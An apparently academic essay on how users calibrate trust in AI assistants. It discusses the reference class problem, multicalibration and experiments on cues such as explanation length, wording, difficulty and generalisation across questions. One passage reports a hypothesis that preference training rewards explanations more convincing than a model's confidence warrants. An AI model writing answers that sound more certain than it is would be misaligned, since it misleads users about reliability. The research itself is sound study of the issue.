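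Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007): the probability we give something can depend on how we classify it, and we can often classify it in several ways. Suppose Ben needs a citation for a tax memo. His office's AI assistant has succeeded on 40% of citations and on 90% of outputs about tax, but nobody there has ever asked it for a tax citation. Both rates are correct, but Ben still has to decide how likely the assistant is to succeed on this one.

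Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, trace the earliest sophisticated answer to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose rule was to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. If a doctor knows only that Eric has jaundice, and that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, the doctor should be 80% confident that Eric has hepatitis. In the office, the rule favours the 40% for citations over the 84% for all outputs. Bacchus and colleagues find such answers compelling in simple cases but object that it isn't easy to say which statistics are suitable. The rule also doesn't help Ben with his tax citation, because citations and tax outputs overlap and neither class contains the other.

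Making the class as narrow as possible doesn't help either. The narrowest class contains only one use, so its success rate is 0 or 1. By that standard, Ben's 40% is wrong for every citation, and only someone who knew all the outcomes in advance would be calibrated. Most slightly wider classes have no data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of a life insurer estimating whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer looks only for past customers identical to Alice, it finds none. It has to include people who differ from her, and its estimate depends on which differences it allows.

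Calling trust a degree of belief, rather than a physical chance, doesn't avoid the problem. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjectivist one, have their own versions of it, though philosophers often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief. To compare Ben's belief about the tax citation with a success rate, somebody still has to choose which uses to count.

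### The situations a user tells apart

In everyday life, people may trust someone to do something in one situation but not in another. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending his car to a friend who had earned his licence in a quiet suburb. The friend then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive alone around the neighbourhood, but not in the city. He proposes that philosophers ask whether A trusts B to do X in context C, instead of whether A trusts B to do X. One objection he considers is that anything could count as a context, which is the reference class problem again.

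One possible answer is to compare trust with the success rate in each kind of situation the user can tell apart, and to divide situations no further. Users can tell two kinds apart if they could sort new outputs into them before learning whether the outputs succeeded. Ana can do this with summaries and citations, so her 84% trust doesn't match the success rate for either. The test can't be whether she trusts the two kinds to different degrees, because she would then have only one situation and would automatically be calibrated within it.

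The main argument for the proposal is that users can adjust their trust only to differences they can detect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% each day in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were as sunny as B's and should have had equally favorable forecasts. But no one could have identified those days in advance, so it makes no sense to demand accuracy on them as a separate group.

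It is harder to say whether Ben's 40% trust is calibrated. Suppose 10 of his 20 citations are to statutes, of which 7 are right, and 10 are to unpublished court decisions, of which 1 is right. Ben isn't a lawyer and can't tell the two kinds apart, because they all look to him like strings of abbreviations and numbers.

Ben's 40% trust is well matched by the proposed standard, because he can't tell the two kinds of citation apart and 8 of the 20 succeed. 40% is also the single number that gives him the lowest average Brier penalty. Yet he trusts statutes 30 points too little and unpublished decisions 30 points too much. A colleague who recognised the difference and trusted them at 70% and 10% would have an average penalty of 0.15, against Ben's 0.24.

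Ben could also run into Ana's problem. If next month's citations are all to unpublished decisions, the AI's success rate on his citations falls to 10% and he overtrusts it on them by 30 points. Matching trust to the success rate in each kind of situation protects a user when the mix of situations changes, but not when the cases within a situation change. Full protection would require what the philosopher Wesley Salmon called homogeneous reference classes. Roth and Tolbert explain that no further selection within such a class would change the probability.

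This standard may excuse people for noticing very little, because a user who can't tell any outputs apart only has to match their trust to the overall success rate. Sometimes that is fair. But Roth and Tolbert recount an incident in which a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few members were, so an estimate based on race alone may have matched the actual frequencies. She was still at fault, because every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin didn't, and she ignored that difference.

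It therefore helps to separate the distinctions a user makes from those the available cues would allow. A citation to a statute usually names a code and a section, while one to an unpublished decision usually has a docket number. Ben could learn to spot this difference in a minute. He is calibrated for the distinctions he makes but not for the ones he could make, which leaves his Brier score 0.09 worse than his colleague's. Showing him what a docket number looks like would help, whereas telling him to trust citations more, or less, would only make his score worse. If nothing visible distinguished the two kinds of citation, any improvement would have to come from the system.

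Researchers can't directly see which distinctions people make. If a user trusts two kinds of output differently, that is good evidence that the user tells them apart, but equal trust proves little, as Ana's case shows. Asking people how much they trust the assistant's citations to unpublished decisions may teach them a new distinction. It would be better to have people first sort outputs into groups they expect to succeed about equally often, and then ask what percentage of each group they expect to succeed. People may still sort more carefully in a study than they do at work, so the researcher will always partly shape the list of situations.

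### Small situations give noisy rates

Dividing the outcomes into more kinds of situation leaves fewer for estimating each rate. If the assistant's success rates came from a real office's records, each would have a margin of error. The last column below gives the range of long-run rates compatible with each count (the 95% Wilson confidence interval).

| | Successes | Observed rate | Compatible long-run rates |
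|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 84 of 100 | 84% | 76% to 90% |
| Summaries | 76 of 80 | 95% | 88% to 98% |
| Citations | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Citations to statutes | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Citations to unpublished decisions | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |

These ranges are wide but narrow enough to reveal large errors. Ana's 84% is far above the range for citations and slightly below the range for summaries, so the office can tell from the records that she is miscalibrated in both. It couldn't tell from them that Ben was right and that a user who trusted citations at 55% was wrong. To estimate the rate for citations to within 5 points either way, the office would need to check about 370 citations.

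Ben's 40% falls just inside both of the bottom two ranges, so neither count alone rules it out. Comparing the counts directly is more informative. If the assistant were equally good at both kinds of citation, a split as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur only about 2% of the time. The office therefore has fairly good evidence that the assistant's success rates for the two kinds differ, even though it can't estimate either rate precisely.

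The shortage of data grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten yes-or-no cues, such as whether the answer is long or whether it concerns tax, produce 1,024 combinations, so an office that has checked 100 outputs would have no data on most of them. A user who meets a new kind of task also lacks data. After one failed translation, the observed success rate for translations is 0%, but one failure doesn't show that the assistant can never translate. A sensible estimate starts from the success rate for broader classes and moves towards the observed translation rate as results come in. Narrow classes are therefore the better standard only when there is enough data to estimate their rates.

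### When the overall rate is enough

An office may have to choose between using the assistant for everything and not using it at all, perhaps because it must buy one licence and can't control how people use it. Suppose every success saves 10 minutes and every failure wastes 30. Over 100 outputs the office gains $84 \times 10 - 16 \times 30 = 360$ minutes, so it should adopt the assistant. The only success rate this calculation uses is the overall one, so Ana, Ben and Carla would all predict the gain correctly, and Carla's errors about summaries and citations would do no harm.

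This stops being true, even for an all-or-nothing choice, when failures do more harm in some situations than in others. Suppose each failed citation wastes two hours because someone has to correct a court filing, with everything else the same. Summaries still save the office 640 minutes, but citations lose it 1,360, for a net loss of 720 minutes. Ben would predict this loss exactly. Ana's average trust is exactly right, but she expects about 3 failed citations rather than 12, so she would predict a gain of 72 minutes and wrongly recommend buying the licence.

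The overall rate is enough for a decision about all uses together if the mix of uses stays the same and a success or failure matters as much in one situation as in any other. It also requires the least data and gives everyone in the office a common number to discuss.

Some philosophers also assess reliability at the level of the whole system. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. If this definition were applied to all the office's uses together, the assistant would count as reliable, and Ana would be justified in believing a citation that is more likely wrong than right. Durán can avoid this result because he endorses the philosopher William Alston's view that a reliable instrument performs well over "an appropriate range of cases". But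 someone then has to decide which range is appropriate, which means choosing a reference class.

### Confidence as cue validity

Psychologists faced a similar question when they studied people's confidence in their own knowledge. Many experiments had found that people were overconfident, meaning that their average confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions exceeded the share they got right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of this effect came from how researchers chose the questions.

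In their theory, someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first tries to remember the populations. If that fails, they build a "probabilistic mental model". They place the question in a reference class, such as German cities, and search for a cue that separates the two cities, starting with the cues they consider most valid. One cue is whether a city has a football team in Germany's top league. Among the larger West German cities in 1988/89, when only one city of a pair had such a team, that city was bigger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern chooses the city with the team and is about 91% confident. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so the person would move on to another cue. If no cue applies, they guess and say they are 50% confident.

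On this account, people's confidence in an answer equals how often they believe a cue gives the right answer within a particular reference class, rather than how often they are right in general. Their confidence will be well calibrated if they have learned how often the cue is actually right and the questions are a fair sample of the class. But quiz writers tend to choose misleading questions. For example, most people wrongly think Rome is further south than New York. When a quiz contains many such questions, cues that usually work fail more often than they do in the class as a whole.

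Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the theory with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The city questions covered every pair in a random sample of 25 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. After each answer the students said how confident they were, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right.

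| | Selected general-knowledge questions | Randomly sampled city questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Error in estimated number correct, out of 50 | −1.2 | about −9 |

The students' overconfidence disappeared when the questions were a random sample. To check whether the subject matter was responsible, the researchers selected 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were overconfident again. This rules out the subject of cities as the explanation, but the selected questions were both unrepresentative and hard, so the check can't show which of the two caused the overconfidence.

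The −0.9 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that students were calibrated overall. On the random sample, they were underconfident at the lower end of the scale and overconfident at the upper end, and these errors cancelled out. When they were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time. In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence on the random sample was 1.8 points for those who used a scale from 50% to 100% and 3.7 points for those who used one from 0% to 100%. The 3.7-point figure is about three standard errors above zero, but far below the 14 to 16 points on the selected questions.

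The bottom row of the table shows that, on the random sample, students whose average confidence in single answers matched their accuracy still underestimated their total score by about 9 out of 50, or 18 percentage points. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by a change of reference class. A question about one answer makes people think of German cities, while a question about their total score makes them think of other quizzes they have taken, which were usually harder. A user may likewise give inconsistent answers to "How often is this assistant right?" and "How likely is this citation to be right?" A researcher who wants to compare trust with the success rate in each situation should therefore ask about individual outputs in those situations, rather than infer trust in them from a general opinion of the system.

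Gigerenzer (1991) took the argument further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*. He held that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning, including overconfidence, don't violate probability theory, because confidence in a single case and a relative frequency are different things. Even if he is right, comparing trust with a success rate can still show that trust is too high. A user who trusts each of several hundred citations at 84%, and sees 40% succeed, may be coherent but still trusts those citations too much.

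Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research on biases Gigerenzer was attacking, replied in 1996 that people's judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases, so asking about frequencies doesn't solve the problem. Overconfidence was one of three biases at the centre of the exchange, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, offer a rival explanation, in which people attend too much to how strongly the evidence points one way and too little to how reliable it is. A user impressed by a fluent, detailed citation would be making this mistake, and a representative sample of citations wouldn't prevent it.

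Under both explanations, a badly chosen set of tasks can make people look more overconfident than they are. The explanations differ on whether people correctly learn how valid each cue is. The Konstanz students had grown up in Germany and were judging their own knowledge of its cities, which is a very favourable case for learning. Users of an AI system are judging something less familiar that may change with every new version.

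### Multicalibration

An output belongs to many classes at once, so one response to the reference class problem is to require calibration in many of them together instead of looking for the right one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call this multicalibration. They developed it for algorithms that predict outcomes for people, such as whether a borrower will repay, but the definition also works for a user's trust in outputs.

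Take a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of sets of outputs, which may overlap. For a set $S$ in the collection and a level of trust $v$, let $S_v$ be the outputs in $S$ that the user trusts to degree $v$. Trust is multicalibrated with respect to $\mathcal{C}$, up to a tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\bigl|\,\text{success}(S_v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every level } v.$$

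The full definition makes an exception for levels that contain only a tiny share of a set's outputs.

The three conditions at the start of this section differ in how finely they divide the outputs, and $\mathcal{C}$ makes that choice explicit. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the set of all outputs, multicalibration is the same as calibration at each level of trust, and Ana passes. If it contains the set of summaries and the set of citations, she fails and Ben passes. If it also contains the set of citations to statutes, Ben fails. Multicalibration is more flexible than calibration within situations, since a user may trust some citations more than others, provided the citations trusted at each level succeed at that rate.

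To decide which sets belong in the collection, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are known, a group that did better than predicted. Either the algorithm overlooked the group's potential or the group was lucky. They propose to hold the algorithm responsible for every sufficiently large group that a computation of limited complexity could have identified from the data, for example by combining four attributes. This partly resembles the standard based on available cues, which holds Ben responsible for overlooking docket numbers but not for failing to foresee which statutes would be wrong. The difference is that a computer can easily detect combinations of attributes that no person would notice.

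Their method for reaching multicalibration is to find a set where the predictions are off, move those predictions to the observed rate, and repeat until no such set remains. The first step changes Ana's 84% for citations to 40%, which lowers her Brier score from 0.134 to 0.096. The second changes her 84% for summaries to 95%, which lowers the score to 0.086. She now has the same numbers as Ben. Each correction improves the Brier score, and the score can't go below zero, so the procedure must end. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all.

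Because the sets can overlap, multicalibration avoids some of the shortage of data. With ten yes-or-no cues, $\mathcal{C}$ could contain just 20 sets, one for the presence and one for the absence of each cue, rather than 1,024 combinations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of examples their algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

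where $\gamma$ is the share of cases in the smallest set. Going from a thousand sets to a million only doubles this bound. Halving the size of the smallest set nearly triples it, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Small sets and demands for precision are therefore much more expensive than a long list of sets.

Overlapping sets also help compare users who draw different distinctions. Suppose Ana distinguishes two situations and a colleague distinguishes nine. Their Brier scores on the same outputs would show whose trust is more useful, since computing them requires no list of situations. Judging each person separately by their own situations would not show this. Roth and Tolbert describe a method that also finds where the less accurate person goes wrong. When two sets of predictions often disagree, the method collects the cases where the first predictor gives a clearly higher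 number and, separately, those where the second does. It then counts the successes in the larger group. The two predictors' averages in that group are far apart, so at least one must be far from the observed success rate, and correcting that predictor's numbers improves its Brier score.

The only large disagreement between Ana and Ben is about citations, where she puts the success rate at 84% and he puts it at 40%. Checking the 20 citations gives 8 successes, which matches Ben's figure. Repeating the procedure brings any two predictors into approximate agreement, but closer agreement needs a lot of data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take up to 34,000 cases to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. Few offices check that many outputs, so most could use the method only for large disagreements.

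Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many predictions eases the reference class problem, because two sets of predictions that differ widely on many cases can't both fit the evidence well. They think no amount of data solves it for a single case. One output hardly moves the average of a large class, so Ben could trust his tax citation at 40%, 65% or 90% and still be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for both citations and tax outputs.

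## Which situations and cues do users tell apart?

Ben can trust summaries more than citations because he can see which of the two he asked for. He can't see how likely a particular output is to be right, so he has to infer it from cues he can notice. Egon Brunswik's lens model describes judgements of this kind. For example, people infer a distant tree's height from cues such as the size of its image on the retina and how far away it seems. Each cue is only partly reliable, and people may give it too much or too little weight.

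Schlicker and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Users can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so they form an impression of it from cues. The accuracy of that impression depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether users detect and use them (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025, *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*). In the office, docket numbers are relevant and available cues, but Ben doesn't detect them. If he learned to recognise them but still trusted every citation at 40%, he would be detecting the cue without using it.

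For any cue, we can therefore ask whether users respond to it and whether it predicts success. When a cue is either present or absent, both questions have answers in percentage points. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the system's success rates with and without the cue, and let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be the user's average trust with and without it. Then

$$\text{validity} = r_1 - r_0, \qquad \text{use} = t_1 - t_0.$$

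If the cue is that the output is a summary rather than a citation, its validity is 95 − 40 = 55 points. Ben's use of the cue is also 55 points, Ana's is 0, and Carla's is −20 because she responds to it in the wrong direction. If a user's trust matches the success rate in both situations, their use of the cue equals its validity. The reverse doesn't hold, since someone who trusted summaries at 85% and citations at 30% would also have a use of 55 points but would undertrust both.

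*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to whether people notice false information from AI systems such as airline chatbots and medical assistants. It distinguishes doubts prompted by the answer itself, for example because it contradicts itself, from doubts based on the user's knowledge that a certain kind of content, such as a citation or a policy detail, is error-prone. Because users can recognize the kind of question before asking it, only the second kind of doubt can lead them not to ask the system at all.

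### Cues in the answer

Researchers have studied features of the answer much more than what people know about kinds of content. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, 14 manipulated features of the answer and only three manipulated this knowledge. Features of the answer can be poor guides to whether it is true, because a false answer can be as fluent, confident and coherent as a true one.

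Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show how poorly people judge whether a language model's answers are correct. In the first set of experiments, 122 people saw answers with the explanations that the models write by default. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

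| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (0.5 is guessing)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
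| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, their calibration error was at least about twice the model's, mostly because they trusted the answers too much. On the trivia questions, the gap between their calibration error and the model's was small. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better calibrated than the rest, and there was no good evidence that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

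The high share of hard questions explains part of the overtrust on trivia, since GPT-4o mini got 63% of the experiment's questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. The hard questions can't explain much of the gap between the model and people in telling right answers from wrong ones. They lowered the model's AUC from 0.85 to 0.78, but that is still far above people's 0.59.

A second set of experiments, with 179 people, varied the explanations. The researchers instructed each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements of confidence had about nine. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, although the model had chosen its answer before writing the explanation, so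 the extra words couldn't have improved it. The longer explanations also didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence, and the data moderately favoured no real difference. Length was therefore a cue that people used but that had no validity in this experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether length predicts success in everyday use, where nobody instructs the model to write more about some answers than others.

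People responded even more strongly to the wording. For all three models, trust rose with each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". But the researchers had chosen the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so a "sure" answer was no more likely to be right than a "not sure" one. To see the effect of wording that reflected the model's confidence, they reanalysed only the judgements in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above that. Among these judgements both gaps narrowed, as the table shows. For trivia, people's calibration error fell below the model's own, which was possible because the model was underconfident there.

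This is good evidence that people can use wording when it is a valid cue, but weaker evidence about how much they would benefit. No participant used a system whose wording was consistently informative, and the researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, which is still better than the default explanations, but by less. On the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers, better discrimination didn't lead to more correct answers, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted.

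Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why default explanations fail to reflect the model's confidence. Developers train models on people's preferences among answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward explanations that are too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments don't test either hypothesis.

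All three models are several generations old, and newer ones write differently, but their ability to judge their own answers was typical of later results too. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, the AUC of models' confidence falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, across many methods and models. This roughly limits how well wording can help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Even a user who knew exactly how confident the model was, but nothing else about the question, would often trust a wrong answer more than a right one.

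Contradictions are a more dependable cue, because an answer that contradicts itself must contain something false, though a consistent answer may still be wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work which found that people looking up facts are more sensitive to whether an answer is consistent than to whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues showed that what people have heard about language models affects their use of this cue. Before a fact-finding task, some of their 604 participants watched a five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and others watched no video. Those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The video contained no information about any particular answer, so it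 probably changed how closely people read or how readily they excused an inconsistency.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Difficulty is an obvious cue. If a person fails an easy sum, we expect them to fail a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, which they call human projection. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about one in five at every level of difficulty.

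A further 911 people each solved ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accurate estimates. Their average estimate was 80%, almost exactly ChatGPT's success rate. But the estimates fell from about 90% on the problems people found easiest to about 65% on those they found hardest, so people overtrusted ChatGPT by about 10 points on the easiest problems and undertrusted it by about 15 on the hardest. This is a real example of errors that cancel out in the average, like Carla's. Difficulty had a validity of about 0 and a use of about 25 points.

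People did distinguish ChatGPT from a human to some extent. Another 222 participants estimated how a randomly chosen person had done, and their estimates fell twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. Difficulty was a valid cue for human test-takers, and participants if anything used it too little. People seem to have applied the same rule to ChatGPT, but half as strongly.

Projection also affects what people infer from seeing an answer. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT to solve a hard problem, showed them how it had done on another problem, and asked again. Trust fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This response would be right if ability were a single scale, which is the assumption behind tests for students, because someone who failed an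 easy problem would then very probably be weak, whereas almost anyone might fail a hard one. It is wrong when a system's failures are unrelated to difficulty.

If people think of ability as a single scale, they should find it hard to believe that an AI is better than humans at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux created such a case by selecting problems so that the AI succeeded on 66% of both the easy and the hard ones, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a human or the AI, saw each result, and then chose who should do ten more of each kind. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would lead to success 72% of the time on average, against 66% for giving it everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants made the best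 choice and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are imprecise, but the result supports the idea that people are more likely to judge an AI as they would a person when it seems human.

The same pattern may extend beyond difficulty. A field experiment with 905 current or expecting parents used a real parenting chatbot that sometimes answered the wrong question. Some parents saw errors that a person might plausibly make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless but stranger errors, such as advice on baby food. The strange errors lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance 80% more than the plausible errors did. Of the parents who saw strange errors,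 39% then chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw plausible errors. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one group's average estimate didn't match its success rate.

However, errors on easy tasks don't always reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The auction was designed so that their best strategy was to bid exactly what that chance was worth to them.

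| | One error in ten | Three errors | Five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's success rate in the demonstration | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Average bid | 27 cents | 24 cents | 21 cents |
| Bid as a share of the reward | 54% | 48% | 42% |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected. But the average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a questionnaire, people who saw errors on easy diagrams did lower their general expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more.

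The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux may come partly from how many results participants had seen. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants revised their beliefs after a single answer, and the kind of problem was one of the few things they could learn from. Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results and then a summary with the percentage of errors. Someone who has just read that the tool fails 30% of the time has less need to judge its ability by which diagrams it got wrong. The experiment also compares average bids, which could be the same even if a group had learned exactly which diagrams to avoid, so it doesn't show whether people expected the tool to fail on the same kind of diagram again.

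The last row of the table gives the probability of success at which the average bid breaks even. It fell by 12 points as the tool's success rate fell by 40 points, which looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution. But bids are an indirect measure of trust. Participants had to write the description themselves, and they may have doubted their own skill or disliked gambling, either of which would lower every bid.

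Difficulty can still be a useful cue for some AI systems. The school problems covered a limited range, and across a wider one, from simple sums to research mathematics, AI systems would probably also fail more often on what people find hardest. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, and current models solve nearly all school problems of this kind. With newer systems too, people start with a rule they learned from other people, and they need to check whether it holds for each system. Children do something similar. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children who watched AI attempt visual puzzles expected it to succeed partly because they found the puzzles easy themselves. Its failures still surprised them after they had seen several.

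### Generalising from one answer to another

Users also use the answers they have seen from a model to predict whether it will get a new question right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind these predictions the human generalisation function. The function gives the probability a person assigns to a model answering one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

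The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. They didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds and used it to choose more of those. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

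The revisions were fairly predictable. On new pairs, BERT distinguished those that changed people's estimates from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. On random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

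Generalising in this way can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A's limits will use it only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. The same user may conclude that B is good at mathematics and use it for all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, B will be right 67% of the time. For every arithmetic question, the user gets one more right answer from B than from A, but also one wrong answer, so the user is worse off with B if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

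Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models. Let $y$ be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and let $b$ be a person's belief that it will. The score, averaged over pairs of questions, is

$$\frac{E[\,yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,]}{E[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. A higher $\alpha$ represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. With a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca the best, 0.392.

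The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average of $1-b$ over the questions a model gets wrong. The scores imply that the average belief in a wrong answer was roughly 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. These beliefs were also BERT's predictions rather than the beliefs of people who had used the models, and the test sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The score also doesn't apply the threshold it represents, since someone who required 99% confidence wouldn't rely on an answer they gave a 63% chance of being right. The explanation is still plausible: a model that is usually right gives people more successes to generalise from, and they extend some of the extra trust to questions it gets wrong.

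### Trust in a system as a whole

If a failed citation also lowers Ana's trust in summaries, her trust is partly system-wide, meaning she trusts or distrusts the assistant as a whole rather than each function separately. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) looked for system-wide trust among 203 people who answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of the participants then saw the actual scores.

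People did distinguish between topics. A statistical model with a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted their later estimates better than a model with a single ability. But they expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even though the scores they saw varied between topics in nearly the same way for both. When the AI turned out to be weak, participants lowered their estimates in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low on average. After 16 sets, their estimates were still too close to the AI's overall average.

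The study's design may exaggerate the mistake. The researchers chose a language model separately for each topic so that the AI's scores would match those of the human partners. Participants may have been right that a single AI system performs more evenly across topics than a person does, even though this was wrong for the combination of models they were shown. The models are also older than today's assistants.

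These results seem to conflict with those of Vafa and colleagues, whose participants usually didn't generalise at all. But those participants saw a single answer, which is weak evidence about an unrelated subject, whereas Kelly and colleagues showed people scores on whole sets of questions. A user may sensibly ignore one wrong answer about a television series when asking about arithmetic, yet trust the system less on every topic after a run of poor scores.

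Both studies asked people for estimates, which may have prompted them to think about topics they would otherwise have ignored. Someone trying to finish a task may never consider whether their kind of question is risky. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check different kinds of content within one design, so it is uncertain how much users distinguish between kinds of question while working, even if they can when a researcher asks.

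Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offers its own chatbot, built on a commercial language model. The 116 who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT said they trusted the university's more and got fewer false answers from it. The university had mostly changed the interface, including the logo and colours, so the researchers suggest that branding served as a cue. The survey can't confirm this, because the two chatbots also differed in other ways, such as how they handled data.

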